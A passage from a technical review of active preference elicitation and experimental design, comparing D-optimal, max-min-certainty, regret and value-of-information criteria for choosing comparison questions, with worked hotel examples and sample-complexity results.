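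The inputs are the attributes of the alternatives, the number to show at once and a starting design. The algorithm, DopeWolfe, builds on the Frank–Wolfe method, which improves the shares step by step:

1. For each subset, add up the current variances of all the margins within it. The larger the sum, the faster the determinant grows when that subset receives more of the budget.
2. Find the subset with the largest sum.
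3. Move part of the budget to this subset, taking the same proportion from all the others. The amount is whatever makes the determinant largest.

The standard method would have to examine all 17 trillion subsets at every step. DopeWolfe instead examines a new random sample of subsets, 100,000 in this case. It first computes the variances of all 4,950 margins, so scoring a subset of ten only requires adding 45 stored numbers. Each step adds at most one subset to the design, which keeps the final list of questions short.

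Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that the shares approach the optimum, but their bound on the number of steps grows with the ratio of all subsets to sampled ones, which is about 170 million here. The proof pessimistically assumes that a step makes no progress unless the sample contains the best subset, and they saw no such slowdown in practice. With 161,700 possible subsets of three, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes, and about 100 steps were usually enough. With 17 trillion subsets, it is hard to check how close the result is to the optimum.

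Like Dope, the method leaves out p(1−p) and fixes the shares before anyone answers. It suits a large labelling project with a settled plan better than a conversation with one user.

### Gradient approximation

Shen and colleagues need to select a batch quickly after each round of training a reward model. They start with a pool of 20,000 candidate pairs, the attributes from the network's final layer and the current estimates of p. They imagine that the batch includes the whole pool, and calculate how much the determinant would fall if the weight of each pair were reduced slightly. For each pair, this effect is proportional to

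p(1−p) × (variance the margin would have after answers to the entire pool).

The batch consists of the pairs with the highest scores. Selecting them takes one matrix inversion and one sort, whereas greedy selection updates the scores after every choice. Shen and colleagues describe the method as fast enough to select pairs in real time while people use an interface.

The method is fast, but it can choose redundant pairs because it scores every pair before choosing any. Suppose the pool contains two identical pairs that give information about one attribute and ten identical pairs that give the same amount about another. The first two score 1/2 each, and the other ten score 1/10 each. A batch of two then contains both copies of the first pair and nothing about the second attribute, so its determinant is zero. Greedy selection with a weak prior would choose one pair of each kind. Shen and colleagues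 mention the option of drawing pairs at random in proportion to their scores, which makes such duplication less likely.

### Cost per question

So far, every question has counted equally against the budget, but ranking ten hotels takes longer than comparing two. Zhao and colleagues choose the combination of person and question with the highest value of

(expected criterion after the answer − criterion now) / cost of the answer.

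After each answer, the system subtracts the cost and removes any question that it can no longer afford.

When gains are divided by cost, the determinant and its logarithm can favour different questions. Suppose a pairwise comparison costs 1 unit and would multiply the determinant by 1.3, while a full ranking costs 5 units and would triple it. Relative to the current determinant, the gain per unit of cost is 0.3 for the comparison and 0.4 for the ranking, so the ranking scores higher. But five comparisons that each multiplied the determinant by 1.3 would multiply it by 3.7 for the same cost. Using the logarithm avoids this bias towards large questions. Zhao and colleagues define D-optimality by the determinant itself, which may be one reason why their D-optimal system almost always chose full rankings.

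To estimate the costs, they timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One group of 202 workers ranked sets of two to ten New York hotels by dragging them into order. The other 206 saw ten hotels at a time and ranked only their top k, with k between 1 and 10. Straight lines fitted to the times gave

- full ranking of l hotels: 5.33 × l seconds
- top k of ten hotels: 1.38 × k + 32.25 seconds

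The workers earned $0.30 for an average of 341.5 seconds of work, or about $3.16 an hour. At that rate, a full ranking costs about $0.0047 per hotel, and ranking the top k of ten hotels costs $0.028 plus $0.0012 for each hotel ranked.

Most of the time in the second formula is fixed. Choosing a favourite out of ten hotels takes about 34 seconds, and each further place in the ranking adds only 1.4 seconds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that workers spend most of their time reading the descriptions and forming preferences, which they have to do whatever k is.

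The next table compares time with information gained, assuming that each hotel has its own parameter and that all hotels are equally attractive. Information is the sum of the diagonal entries of the information matrix, which is 0.5 for one comparison.

| Question | Seconds | Information | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two | 10.7 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| Rank five | 26.7 | 2.72 | 6.1 |
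| Choose the best of ten | 33.6 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Rank the top four of ten | 37.8 | 3.52 | 5.6 |
| Rank ten | 53.3 | 7.07 | 8.0 |

Ranking all ten options provides almost three times as much information per minute as pairwise comparisons. Choosing only the best of ten provides the least information per minute, because the worker reads all ten options but reports only one choice. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, each of the three criteria rarely selected this type of question.

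These figures apply to hotels described by four numbers. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that people make the eighth pick as carefully as the first, but Thekumparampil and colleagues doubt that people can give high-quality rankings of many options. Long chatbot answers take more time to read, so each extra place in the ranking adds proportionally less time, but long answers are also harder to keep in mind. A team working with long texts should run its own timing study and check how consistently people rank the lower places.

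### Batches

Waiting for each answer before choosing the next question is impractical when many annotators work at once. Zhao and Jun select pairs in batches of 50 because labels arrive with a delay. The 50 pairs with the highest scores would often include near-duplicates. Selecting pairs greedily and updating the covariance matrix after each selection avoids many of these. The update does not require an answer if the estimates stay fixed.

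The later questions in a batch rely on outdated estimates. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125 to 1,000 pairs and found that their D-optimal methods did better with smaller batches. Retraining their reward model on 10,000 answers took a few minutes, much less time than people needed to provide the answers, so they recommend small batches and frequent retraining.

Outdated estimates probably do more harm under MPC, which uses the estimated margins directly. In the running example, a batch of 50 questions chosen for a full ranking would all compare B and C. Fifty answers would typically move the estimated margin by about 0.24, more than the current estimate of 0.2. If there were other close pairs, the first few answers could make one of them the weakest comparison, but the rest of the batch would still be about B and C.

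### Confidence bounds after adaptive questioning

Adaptive questioning makes certainties less reliable, especially when they also determine when to stop. Suppose B and C are exactly tied and a system keeps asking about them until their certainty exceeds 2. Chance alone will eventually push it past 2. The system then stops with an apparent 97.7% probability that it has the right order, although neither alternative is better. If the number of questions had been fixed in advance, the certainty would have exceeded 2 only about 5% of the time.

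Zhao and Jun's main algorithm collects some of its data twice because standard confidence bounds require a fixed list of questions. In each round, it divides the questions among the pairs according to the previous estimates, collects answers and fits the model to the new answers alone. It then stops targeting the pairs whose estimated margins are clearly different from zero. When no targets are left, the list of questions is fixed. The algorithm then repeats every question from these rounds and fits the final model only to the second set of answers.

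This repetition doubles the number of answers in the main phase, and the final model does not directly use the first half. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule, based on how far each interval must shrink, skips the repetition and fits the model to all the answers, so the bound does not strictly apply to its intervals. They point out that many methods for finding a single best option do not need the repetition, because those methods return only a choice. But a reward model has to give reliable margins for every pair.

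## Why the weakest comparison limits a fully correct ranking

A ranking is fully correct only if every pair is in the right order, so one reversed pair makes it wrong, however precisely the other pairs are measured. This is the main argument for MPC, which raises the certainty of the weakest comparison.

Some tasks depend on the whole order. Zhao and Jun argue that scoring chatbot answers is one of them. Suppose a reward model gives the best of three answers the highest score but ranks the other two in the wrong order. Its regret is zero because it picks the right answer, but training also uses the other two scores, which are misleading. In *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking from Noisy Comparisons*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019) point to elections and other winner-takes-all contests, where a few votes can change the result and an approximately correct order is not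 enough.

### The chance of at least one error

Let e be the chance that the estimated order of the weakest pair is wrong, which follows from its certainty under the normal approximation. Then

e ≤ chance of at least one error ≤ (number of pairs) × e.

The lower bound holds because an error in the weakest pair is enough to make the ranking wrong. The upper bound holds because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the pairs' individual error probabilities. Both bounds hold regardless of how the errors are correlated.

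In the running example, the error chances are 0.269 for B–C, 0.0008 for A–B and 0.0003 for A–C. They add up to 0.270, so the chance of a wrong ranking is between 26.9% and 27.0%. Removing all doubt about A–B and A–C would lower this chance by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

For a full ranking, the upper bound has to include only the neighbouring pairs, because any wrong order reverses at least one of them. With 100 hotels, the multiplier is 99 instead of 4,950.

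The two bounds are far apart when many pairs are about equally weak. If all 99 neighbouring pairs have a certainty of 2, the lower bound is 2.3% and the upper bound is above 100%. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be about 90%. To keep the upper bound below 5%, every neighbouring pair must have a certainty of about 3.3.

With a small budget, raising the minimum certainty may not be the best way to avoid errors. Suppose six unrelated pairs have independent errors, and one pair has a certainty of 0.5 while the other five have 0.8. One set of questions would raise the weakest pair to 0.55, and another would raise the other five to 1.2. MPC selects the first set, which gives a 22% chance that all six orders are right, compared with 38% for the second.

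### Why the minimum matters more as answers accumulate

The exact chance of choosing the wrong option is hard to calculate, as Shin, Broadie and Zeevi note in *Tractable Sampling Strategies for Ordinal Optimization*. Researchers therefore often study how fast it falls as the budget grows. *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization* (Glynn and Juneja, 2004) does this for finding the best of d simulated systems.

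Their argument starts from the same two bounds. The chance of a wrong choice is at least the largest error chance between the best system and any competitor, and at most d − 1 times that. Each of these error chances shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. Multiplying by d − 1 doesn't change the exponential rate, so the overall chance falls at the rate of the slowest pair. For normally distributed results, the exponent is half the squared certainty:

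error chance of a pair ≈ exp(−certainty² / 2), apart from factors that change more slowly.

If two pairs have certainties of 3 and 4, the weaker pair is about 43 times as likely to be wrong. With four times as many answers in the same proportions, the certainties double to 6 and 8, and the weaker pair is about 1.6 million times as likely to be wrong. As answers accumulate, almost all of the risk of an incorrect ranking comes from the pairs with the lowest certainty.

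The best allocation makes the rates equal for all competitors of the best system. If they were unequal, moving some runs from a competitor with a fast rate to one with the slowest rate would improve the allocation. The best system needs extra runs because it is part of every relevant comparison. With nine equally good competitors and equal variances, it gets 25% of the budget and each competitor gets about 8%.

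Glynn and Juneja also cover results that are not normally distributed, and show that the normal approximation can mislead when outcomes are lopsided. In one of their examples, three systems produce an event 92%, 99% and 99% of the time, and the aim is to find the system with the lowest rate. The best allocation gives that system 49% of the runs, but the normal approximation gives it 66%. By their formula, the approximate allocation needs about 13% more runs for the same reliability. With rates of 50%, 60% and 60%, the two allocations are almost identical.

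For yes-or-no outcomes, a simple rule gives a sufficient number of runs when the best system's rate differs from every other by at least a known amount. With ten systems and a difference of at least 0.1, about 6,800 runs keep the chance of a wrong choice below 1%. Lowering that chance to 0.1% takes about a third more runs, while halving the difference takes four times as many. The number of runs needed therefore depends far more on the smallest margin than on the required confidence.

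The best allocation depends on the true means, which are unknown at the start. Chen and Ryzhov (2019) describe a line of research, starting with Glynn and Juneja, that uses ideal fixed allocations to guide adaptive ones. Zhao and Jun apply a similar approach to preference data, where alternatives share attributes and each answer is a choice.

### The ideal design for preferences

Zhao and Jun start with a pool of prompts, each with two answers. They want to order the two answers correctly for every prompt, with the probability of any error below a chosen level δ. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known attributes and that no pair is exactly tied.

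They first ask how a designer who already knew the true weights would divide the questions:

1. With high probability, the error in an estimated margin is at most a certain multiple of its standard deviation.
2. If that error is smaller than the true margin, the estimated order is right.
3. The standard deviation divided by the absolute true margin must therefore fall below a fixed threshold for every pair.
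4. The pair with the largest ratio takes the longest to reach the threshold, so the ideal design minimises the largest ratio.

This ratio is 1 divided by the certainty, calculated with the true margin instead of the estimated one. The ideal design therefore maximises the lowest value of this certainty among the offered pairs. If every pair of alternatives is offered, the goal is the same as that of full-ranking MPC, except that it applies to a whole budget and uses the true utilities.

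The next table compares this design with two earlier ones in the running example. The calculations use the estimated utilities as the true ones and leave out the answers already collected.

| Design | A–B | A–C | B–C | Answers until the lowest certainty is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest determinant | 39.2% | 13.8% | 47.0% | 1,820 |
| Smallest largest margin variance | 39.7% | 47.0% | 13.3% | 4,560 |
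| Highest lowest certainty | 1.7% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 930 |

The ideal design still asks some questions about A. Without them, no comparisons would connect A to B or C, and the certainty about A's order relative to each would be zero. A few questions are enough because A's margins are more than ten times as large as the margin between B and C.

### Approaching the ideal in rounds

A real system has to estimate the margins while it asks questions. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm does this in rounds:

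1. In a warm-up phase, it asks enough questions to get a rough estimate of every margin. It divides them so as to minimise the largest margin variance, without the factor p(1−p).
2. It sets a precision, starting at 1, and treats every pair as unresolved.
3. It chooses questions that reduce the largest variance among the unresolved pairs, while also keeping the variances of all pairs low enough for the confidence bounds to hold. It asks enough of them to make the error in each unresolved margin smaller than the precision.
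4. It fits the model to the answers from this round and removes every pair whose estimated margin is larger than the precision.
5. It halves the precision and repeats steps 3 and 4 until no unresolved pairs are left.

If a pair's error is at most 0.25 and its estimated margin is above 0.25, its estimated order must be right. Any pair with a true margin above 0.5 is resolved in this round, because its estimate is above 0.25. The pairs still unresolved after the round therefore have true margins of at most 0.5, and the next round uses the new precision in place of their unknown margins. Dividing every variance by the same number is cruder than dividing each one by its own squared margin, but the margins that matter are soon similar in size. If the smallest margin is 0.2, the algorithm needs at most five rounds.

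The final model uses only the answers from the repetition described in the previous section. That repetition includes every question from the round in which a pair left the list, so the final estimate of the pair's margin is at least as precise as the estimate used to remove it.

### How many answers are enough

Zhao and Jun measure the difficulty of a problem by

ρ* = the largest value of (margin variance per answer) / (margin)² under the ideal design.

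After N answers under that design, the lowest certainty is √(N/ρ*). In the running example, ρ* is about 103, which gives the 930 answers in the table. They prove that the number of answers their algorithm needs is at most a constant times the sum of four terms:

- *Determining the orders.* This term is ρ* times the number of rounds and a logarithm of the number of pairs divided by δ.
- *Keeping the approximation valid.* In each round, the estimates of all the pairs must be precise enough for the confidence bounds to hold, including the pairs that have already left the list.
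- *The warm-up.* This grows roughly with the square of the number of attributes, and with 1/κ, where κ is the smallest p(1−p) of any pair.
- *Rounding.* Each round needs enough questions to turn fractional shares into whole numbers of questions.

Only the first term depends directly on how close the margins are to zero, and it isn't necessarily the largest. With 10 attributes, 100 pairs, margins up to 2 and a 5% chance of error, the warm-up formula gives about 6 million answers. By a rough calculation, the first term would be the largest only if the closest margin were a few hundredths or less. The algorithm also requires the value of κ in advance. Zhao and Jun's practical version uses a warm-up of only five answers per attribute, which the theorem doesn't cover.

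The confidence bounds are cautious too. For 100 pairs and a 5% chance of any error, they require a certainty of about 8.6 even in the first round, while the normal approximation, with the error chances summed over all pairs, requires only 3.3. Since the number of answers grows with the square of the certainty, the bounds require almost seven times as many answers. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which property of a problem makes it hard than for deciding how many answers to collect.

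### A limit for any method

Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of answers needed by any method that keeps the chance of an error below δ whatever the true weights are. Such a method must collect enough evidence to rule out every set of weights that would reverse at least one pair, so the hardest set to rule out determines the bound.

In the running example, suppose the utilities of B and C each moved 0.1 toward the other, making them tied. The chance that a respondent chooses B over C would then be 50% instead of 55%. Comparing B with C is the best way to tell this tie from the original utilities, but each answer provides only about 0.005 nats of evidence on average. For a 1% chance of error, the theorem requires log(1/0.024), or about 3.7 nats, so any method that reliable needs at least 750 answers on average, however good its questions about A are.

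Zhao and Jun compare this lower bound with their own leading term. If no margin exceeds B, the lower bound is at least

8 × p(1−p) at a margin of B × ρ* × log(1/(2.4δ)).

The product of the first two factors is 0.84 for B = 2 but only 0.05 for B = 5. The leading term is therefore close to the best possible, apart from logarithms and constants, when margins are moderate. The theorem guarantees much less when some preferences are very strong.

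The condition on the margins is needed because certainty underestimates the evidence from a lopsided comparison. If the true margin is 5, one alternative wins 99.3% of the time, but reaching a certainty of 3 takes about 54 comparisons because p(1−p) is tiny. That alternative will usually win the first seven comparisons, and if it were no better than the other, the chance of seven straight wins would be at most 1 in 128. Treating the two as equal would also lower the log-likelihood by about 4.9, which exceeds log(100) = 4.6, the minimum for a 1% error chance. Goldberger and Rudi use this drop in log-likelihood instead of the squared certainty, so their method can identify a clear winner sooner. An MPC system could avoid some unnecessary questions about lopsided pairs in the same way.

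### One close pair among many clear ones

Zhao and Jun use a simple example to show how much a rule can waste by ignoring the margins. In their example, d comparisons share no attributes, so an answer about one gives no information about the others. All the margins are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε.

Reaching certainty c for a comparison with margin m takes about c² / (p(1−p)m²) answers. For a certainty of 3, this means 46 answers for a margin of 1 and about 3,600 for a margin of 0.1. The ideal design gives each comparison the number of answers it needs. Always choosing the comparison with the widest interval keeps the variances equal, so it measures every margin as precisely as the smallest one requires.

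| Number of comparisons | Equal variances | Highest lowest certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44,800 | 4,020 |
| 100 | 457,000 | 8,140 |

The table gives the total number of answers needed for all certainties to reach 3 when ε is 0.1. Up to logarithmic factors, the total grows in proportion to d/ε² for the widest-interval rule and to d + 1/ε² for the ideal design.

Zhao and Jun show that their simpler greedy rule achieves the same order as the ideal design here. The rule scores each pair by how far its confidence interval must shrink to exclude zero. At the start, all the intervals are wide and the questions are spread across the comparisons. Once an interval excludes zero, its score becomes negative, and the rule doesn't select that pair while any other pair has a positive score. Each clear comparison gets a moderate number of questions, and the rest go to the close one. Unlike the algorithm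 with rounds, the rule doesn't require knowing κ or solving for the best shares.

The example unusually favours rules that use the margins, because no answer helps with more than one comparison. At the other extreme, suppose price is the only attribute. Doubling a price difference doubles both the margin and its standard deviation, so every pair has the same certainty. The same question is then best for the weakest pair, the determinant and the largest variance. Most preference data fall between these extremes, so the advantage of using the margins depends on how much the attributes of the close pairs overlap with those of the clear ones.

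Zhao and Jun prove the comparison only for this example and give no general bound for the greedy rule. The rule also scores each pair by its own interval, so it can miss an indirect question that would provide more information about the same margin.

### From a full ranking to the best few

The weakest comparison limits how reliable a ranking can be, but the total number of answers also depends on the other close pairs. Ren and colleagues study this for alternatives without attributes. For each alternative, they take the gap between 50% and its chance of beating its closest neighbour. Under some mild conditions, the number of comparisons any reliable method needs is at least proportional to

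the sum over alternatives of 1/gap², times log(n/δ),

plus a smaller term. The bound also holds for methods that know the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the higher-ranked of two neighbouring alternatives wins 60% of the time, except in one pair where it wins 51% of the time. With 100 alternatives, the two in the close pair contribute 20,000 to the sum and the other 98 contribute 9,800, so the close pair accounts for about two thirds of the total. If every neighbouring pair were that close, the sum would be 1,000,000, even though the weakest comparison would still be 51%. Asking people to choose a favourite from a larger set doesn't lower the bound in the worst case.

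Finding the best k alternatives is usually much easier, because the order within the chosen set and within the rest doesn't matter. Goldberger and Rudi review an earlier method for this. The number of comparisons it needs has a similar form, except that each gap is measured to the boundary between the k-th and (k+1)-th alternatives. For 100 alternatives with utilities 0.1 apart, the sum of 1/gap² is about 160,000 for a full ranking and about 5,300 for the best five. This suggests that finding the best five takes roughly a thirtieth as many comparisons, although the constants in the two results differ.

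Their method matches the lower bound for the best k, including the constant, as the allowed chance of error goes to zero. At a 1% chance of error, it can stop later than necessary, because the evidence its stopping rule requires includes a term that grows with the sum of the squared utilities. Adding alternatives far from the boundary can therefore delay the decision. Older methods sometimes stop sooner than even a version of this method that knows the ideal shares in advance, because that version uses the same stopping rule.

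A shortlist can also be the first stage of a longer process. Goldberger and Rudi give the example of using a public leaderboard to pick a few language models, then testing those more carefully for a specific application. The first stage has to pick the right models, but the second can determine their order.

When only the best option matters, the ratio of variance to squared margin is computed only for the differences between that option and its competitors. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* proves that the best allocation for a given set of true weights needs a number of samples within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. A plan fixed without knowing those weights can need up to d times as many samples, where d is the number of attributes. Adaptive questioning can therefore greatly reduce the number of samples needed, even when the goal is only to find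 the best option.

*Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* describes the same ratio as "resolution versus gap". If the available questions give no information about an attribute combination that separates the best option from a competitor, the ratio is infinite and no number of questions is enough. Low certainty can therefore also mean that the list of questions lacks a necessary comparison.

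### What the preference model adds

These results assume different amounts of structure in people's preferences. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) assume very little structure. They rank each alternative by its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, this gives the same order as ranking by utility.

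Their algorithm compares every unresolved alternative with random opponents and keeps a confidence interval for its win rate. The algorithm stops asking about an alternative once the interval shows which group that alternative belongs to. The groups can be a winner and the rest, the best k and the rest, or one group for each place in a full ranking.

Knowing that the Bradley–Terry model holds can provably reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no chance of winning is close to 0 or 1. The savings can be larger when some preferences are nearly certain. Relying on the model when it is wrong can make the ranking less accurate, so a method with fewer assumptions is often sensible if each alternative has its own parameter and the budget is large.

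Known attributes can help much more. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) consider alternatives at known positions in d-dimensional space. The respondent has an unknown ideal point, prefers alternatives closer to it, and always answers consistently. Their algorithm asks about a pair only if earlier answers do not already determine its order. This is the error-free version of asking only about pairs whose confidence interval contains zero.

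Asking only about pairs whose order is still uncertain takes, on average, a number of comparisons proportional to d log n for n alternatives in d dimensions. Each answer rules out some positions for the ideal point, and soon most pairs have the same order at every remaining position. With 100 alternatives in two dimensions, there are about 12 million possible rankings, so the minimum is 24 yes-or-no answers. Choosing pairs at random would take at least 3,500 of the 4,950 possible comparisons for an even chance of determining the full order, because the last uncertain orders depend on a few specific pairs and a random selection is likely to miss at least one.

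## When near ties, stakes or group decisions call for another goal

Under MPC, each question is about the pair whose order is least certain, which is often a near tie. That order may be the hardest to learn and also the least harmful to get wrong.

### The price of a near tie

If only direct comparisons help, reaching a certainty of 2 takes about 400 answers for two hotels whose utilities differ by 0.2, and about 40,000 for two that differ by 0.02. Yet ranking the second pair in the wrong order loses only 0.02 in utility, which is equivalent to $2 if each extra dollar of price lowers a hotel's utility by 0.01. At the pay rate that Zhao and colleagues measured, 40,000 comparisons would cost about $375.

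No number of questions can settle an exact tie. The standard deviation of the margin shrinks as answers come in, but the estimated margin shrinks with it because the true margin is zero, so the certainty averages about 0.8 after any planned number of questions. A system using MPC can therefore keep asking about a tied pair and ask few questions about other pairs with larger margins and certainties of 1 or 1.5.

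Some near ties matter. A hiring panel may be almost indifferent between two candidates, but only one gets the job, so the order means far more to the candidates than to the panel. Even then, asking the panel thousands more questions would only measure a difference it barely perceives, and drawing lots might be just as fair.

### Tolerances and "about equal" answers

A common repair is to set a tolerance δ, a margin below which the order does not matter. The system then needs to know only whether the alternative with the higher estimate could be worse by more than δ. The certainty becomes

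(|estimated margin| + δ) / standard deviation.

The table shows how many direct comparisons bring this ratio to 2 if the estimated margin is correct.

| True margin | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 404 | 180 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 1,110 |
| 0 | no number is enough | 1,600 |

An exact tie is now the hardest case, but it takes a finite number of answers. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number, so the tolerance should be no stricter than the decision requires. Few users could choose a tolerance in log odds. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) expresses it as a percentage, so that a user can accept any alternative that scores within 5% of the best.

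Another fix is to let people answer "about equal". *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) offers this answer to officials comparing public policies. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) also includes it in its model. In both systems, choosing A over B means A's utility is at least B's minus an allowance for error. "About equal" means the two utilities differ by no more than that allowance.

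An "about equal" answer limits the margin between two options from both sides, while a choice limits it from only one. Vayanos and colleagues prove that a system selecting questions by their least helpful answers can ignore "about equal" answers, because a definite choice always leaves at least as many possibilities open. When people are forced to choose, an indifferent person's answers look random, and it takes many questions to recognise the pattern.

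People can be undecided without being indifferent. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast two choices about what a runaway trolley should spare. Most people have no reason to prefer either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but they have strong reasons on both sides when the choice is between their mother and 1,000 strangers.

Forced answers could split evenly in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model would then estimate a margin near zero for each. With a tolerance, the second choice would also count as unimportant. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when the reports did not distinguish indifference from conflict. The distinction still matters for the decision, because either option will do for someone who is indifferent but not for someone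 who is torn.

The third repair is to drop pairs that cannot affect the result, as the "best k" versions of MPC do. This removes ties within the chosen set, but not a near tie between the last alternative inside the set and the first one outside, so these versions can also need a tolerance.

### Weighing errors by their cost

A tolerance separates errors that matter from those that do not. Other criteria count each error in proportion to how much it would reduce utility.

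*Expected loss* is the average utility lost by acting on the current estimates. For a single pair, it averages over the plausible margins and counts zero whenever the estimated order is right. Under the normal approximation, with c for the certainty,

expected loss = standard deviation × [φ(c) − c × Φ(−c)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−c) is the chance that the order is wrong. If the margin and its standard deviation both double, the certainty stays the same but the expected loss doubles.

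*Minimax regret* uses a set of possible weights without assigning them probabilities. An alternative's maximum regret is the most utility the user could lose by getting it instead of the best alternative, under any weights in the set. The system recommends the alternative with the smallest maximum regret and asks questions that are likely to reduce it.

The next table compares the measures for two pairs, using the 95% interval of each margin as the set of possibilities for minimax regret.

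| | Margin 0.02, standard deviation 0.04 | Margin 1, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that the order is wrong | 31% | 16% |
| Expected loss | 0.008 | 0.083 |
| Maximum regret | 0.06 | 0.96 |

MPC targets the first pair, although both loss-based measures are more than ten times as large for the second. The maximum regret in the last row is the interval's half-width minus the estimated margin. The greedy rule of Zhao and Jun uses the same quantity as its score, so it can be read as a regret criterion applied to every pair.

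The *expected value of information* measures how much an answer should improve the decision. It is the expected utility of the alternative chosen after the answer, minus the expected utility of the alternative the system would choose now. A system can compare this gain with the burden of asking and stop asking when the burden is greater.

In the running example, suppose A is fully booked and a traveller must choose between B and C. Choosing B now has an expected loss of 0.053, so no number of questions can be worth more than that. Fifty more comparisons of B with C are worth about 0.028, and the next 50 add about 0.009. Full-ranking MPC would ask more than 1,000 questions about this pair if the estimates did not change. If 10,000 travellers will rely on the answer, the comparisons are worth 10,000 times as much, so many more of them are worthwhile.

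A single question about B and C has no value by this measure, because B stays ahead however the respondent answers. A system that looks only one question ahead could therefore stop too soon. Calculating the value of a batch of questions, as in the example, avoids this.

### Planning for the worst case

Vayanos and colleagues developed their method for decisions such as allocating housing in Los Angeles. They report over 66,000 homeless people there on any given night and 22,769 housing units that became available in a year. Officials can compare two policies but find it hard to state exact weights for fairness and efficiency, and they will answer perhaps ten questions. The method starts with a set of possible weights and uses each answer to rule some out, while allowing for a limited total amount of inconsistency across the answers. It chooses questions so that even the least helpful answers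 lead to a good recommendation.

"Good" can mean a high worst-case utility or a low worst-case regret, and these criteria can favor different policies. Suppose two sets of weights remain possible. Policy X has a utility of 5 under both, while policy Y has 4 under one and 10 under the other. X has the higher worst-case utility, 5 compared with 4. But Y has the lower worst-case regret, because choosing Y could lose only 1 compared with X, while choosing X could lose 5 compared with Y.

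The goal also affects which questions are best. In one simulation by Vayanos and colleagues, each set of questions did better on the measure it was chosen for. Questions chosen to maximise worst-case utility gave a normalised utility of 0.84 and a regret of 0.58, while questions chosen to minimise regret gave a utility of 0.75 and a regret of 0.53.

They also compared their utility version with random questions and four earlier adaptive methods, using 50 simulated users. They scored each method on a scale from 0, the utility guaranteed before any questions, to 1, the utility guaranteed with full knowledge. After ten questions, the worst score among the users was 0.91 for their method, 0.54 for random questions and at most 0.50 for the earlier methods.

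The difference in recommendations was smaller. After five questions, the new method's recommended alternative had an average true rank of 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the best earlier method. After ten questions, the best earlier method was slightly ahead, with 4.0 compared with 4.3. The new method's main advantages are therefore a stronger guarantee and a better recommendation after very few questions. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes its use with online workers who compared policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients.

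### Regret when some answers are wrong

In its basic form, minimax regret treats every answer as certain. One mistaken answer can then exclude the user's true weights for good. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, replace these hard limits with a count of mistakes:

1. Draw several thousand possible sets of weights at random.
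2. For each set, count how many of the user's answers would be mistakes if those weights were the true ones.
3. Keep the sets whose count is within two of the lowest.
4. Ask the user to compare two alternatives that are each the best under some of the remaining sets.
5. Stop when all the remaining sets have the same best alternative.

They tested the method on 1,000 alternatives with simulated users who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The table gives the average number of questions and how often each method found the best alternative. The Bayesian method chooses questions by their approximate value of information and stops when the expected loss falls below 0.001.

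| Attributes | Basic minimax regret | Counting mistakes | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 questions, 60% | 10.7 questions, 100% | 12.1 questions, 97% |
| 4 | 7.8 questions, 34% | 22.2 questions, 100% | 17.9 questions, 99% |
| 5 | 11.9 questions, 34% | 30.4 questions, 97% | 26.5 questions, 97% |
| 6 | 16.7 questions, 28% | 35.9 questions, 100% | 35.9 questions, 100% |

The mistake-counting method took about 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 seconds for the Bayesian method. Basic minimax regret did badly partly because it stopped after about half as many questions, which happened because it treats every answer as correct. The figures also count a recommendation as a failure even if it is almost as good as the best alternative, so they do not show how much utility users lost.

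The simulated users are wrong 10% of the time however close the two alternatives are, so resolving a near tie takes few questions. If a system asks the same question nine times, the majority answer is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, even at a margin of 0.02. The figure of 40,000 comparisons comes from the Bradley–Terry assumption that people answer almost at random when two alternatives are nearly equal. This is plausible for matters of taste, but less so when one of two similar hotels is clearly cheaper and the errors are slips, such as clicking the wrong button.

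### Regret for the top choice or for every pair

Zhao and Jun object that regret for the top choice ignores the order of the remaining alternatives. Whether this is a defect depends on how the system will use the utilities. A traveller who books one hotel loses nothing if the model ranks the eighth and ninth hotels in the wrong order. The same is true when a chatbot generates several answers and shows only the one with the highest score. For these uses, regret for the top choice is the right measure, and questions about the other alternatives are useful only if they help to identify the best one.

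Their objection is right for reward models used in training, but it supports including every pair, not giving every pair equal weight. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so reversing two answers whose utilities differ by 0.02 should change the training much less than reversing two that differ by 1. Adding up the expected loss over all pairs would account for both the full order and the size of the errors. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

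### Stopping when the choice is good enough

In November 2026, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek applied the case for a tolerance to finding a single best alternative. They work with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method in which people state how many times better one alternative is than another, usually on a scale up to 9. This gives more information than a simple choice, and people compare each pair at most once.

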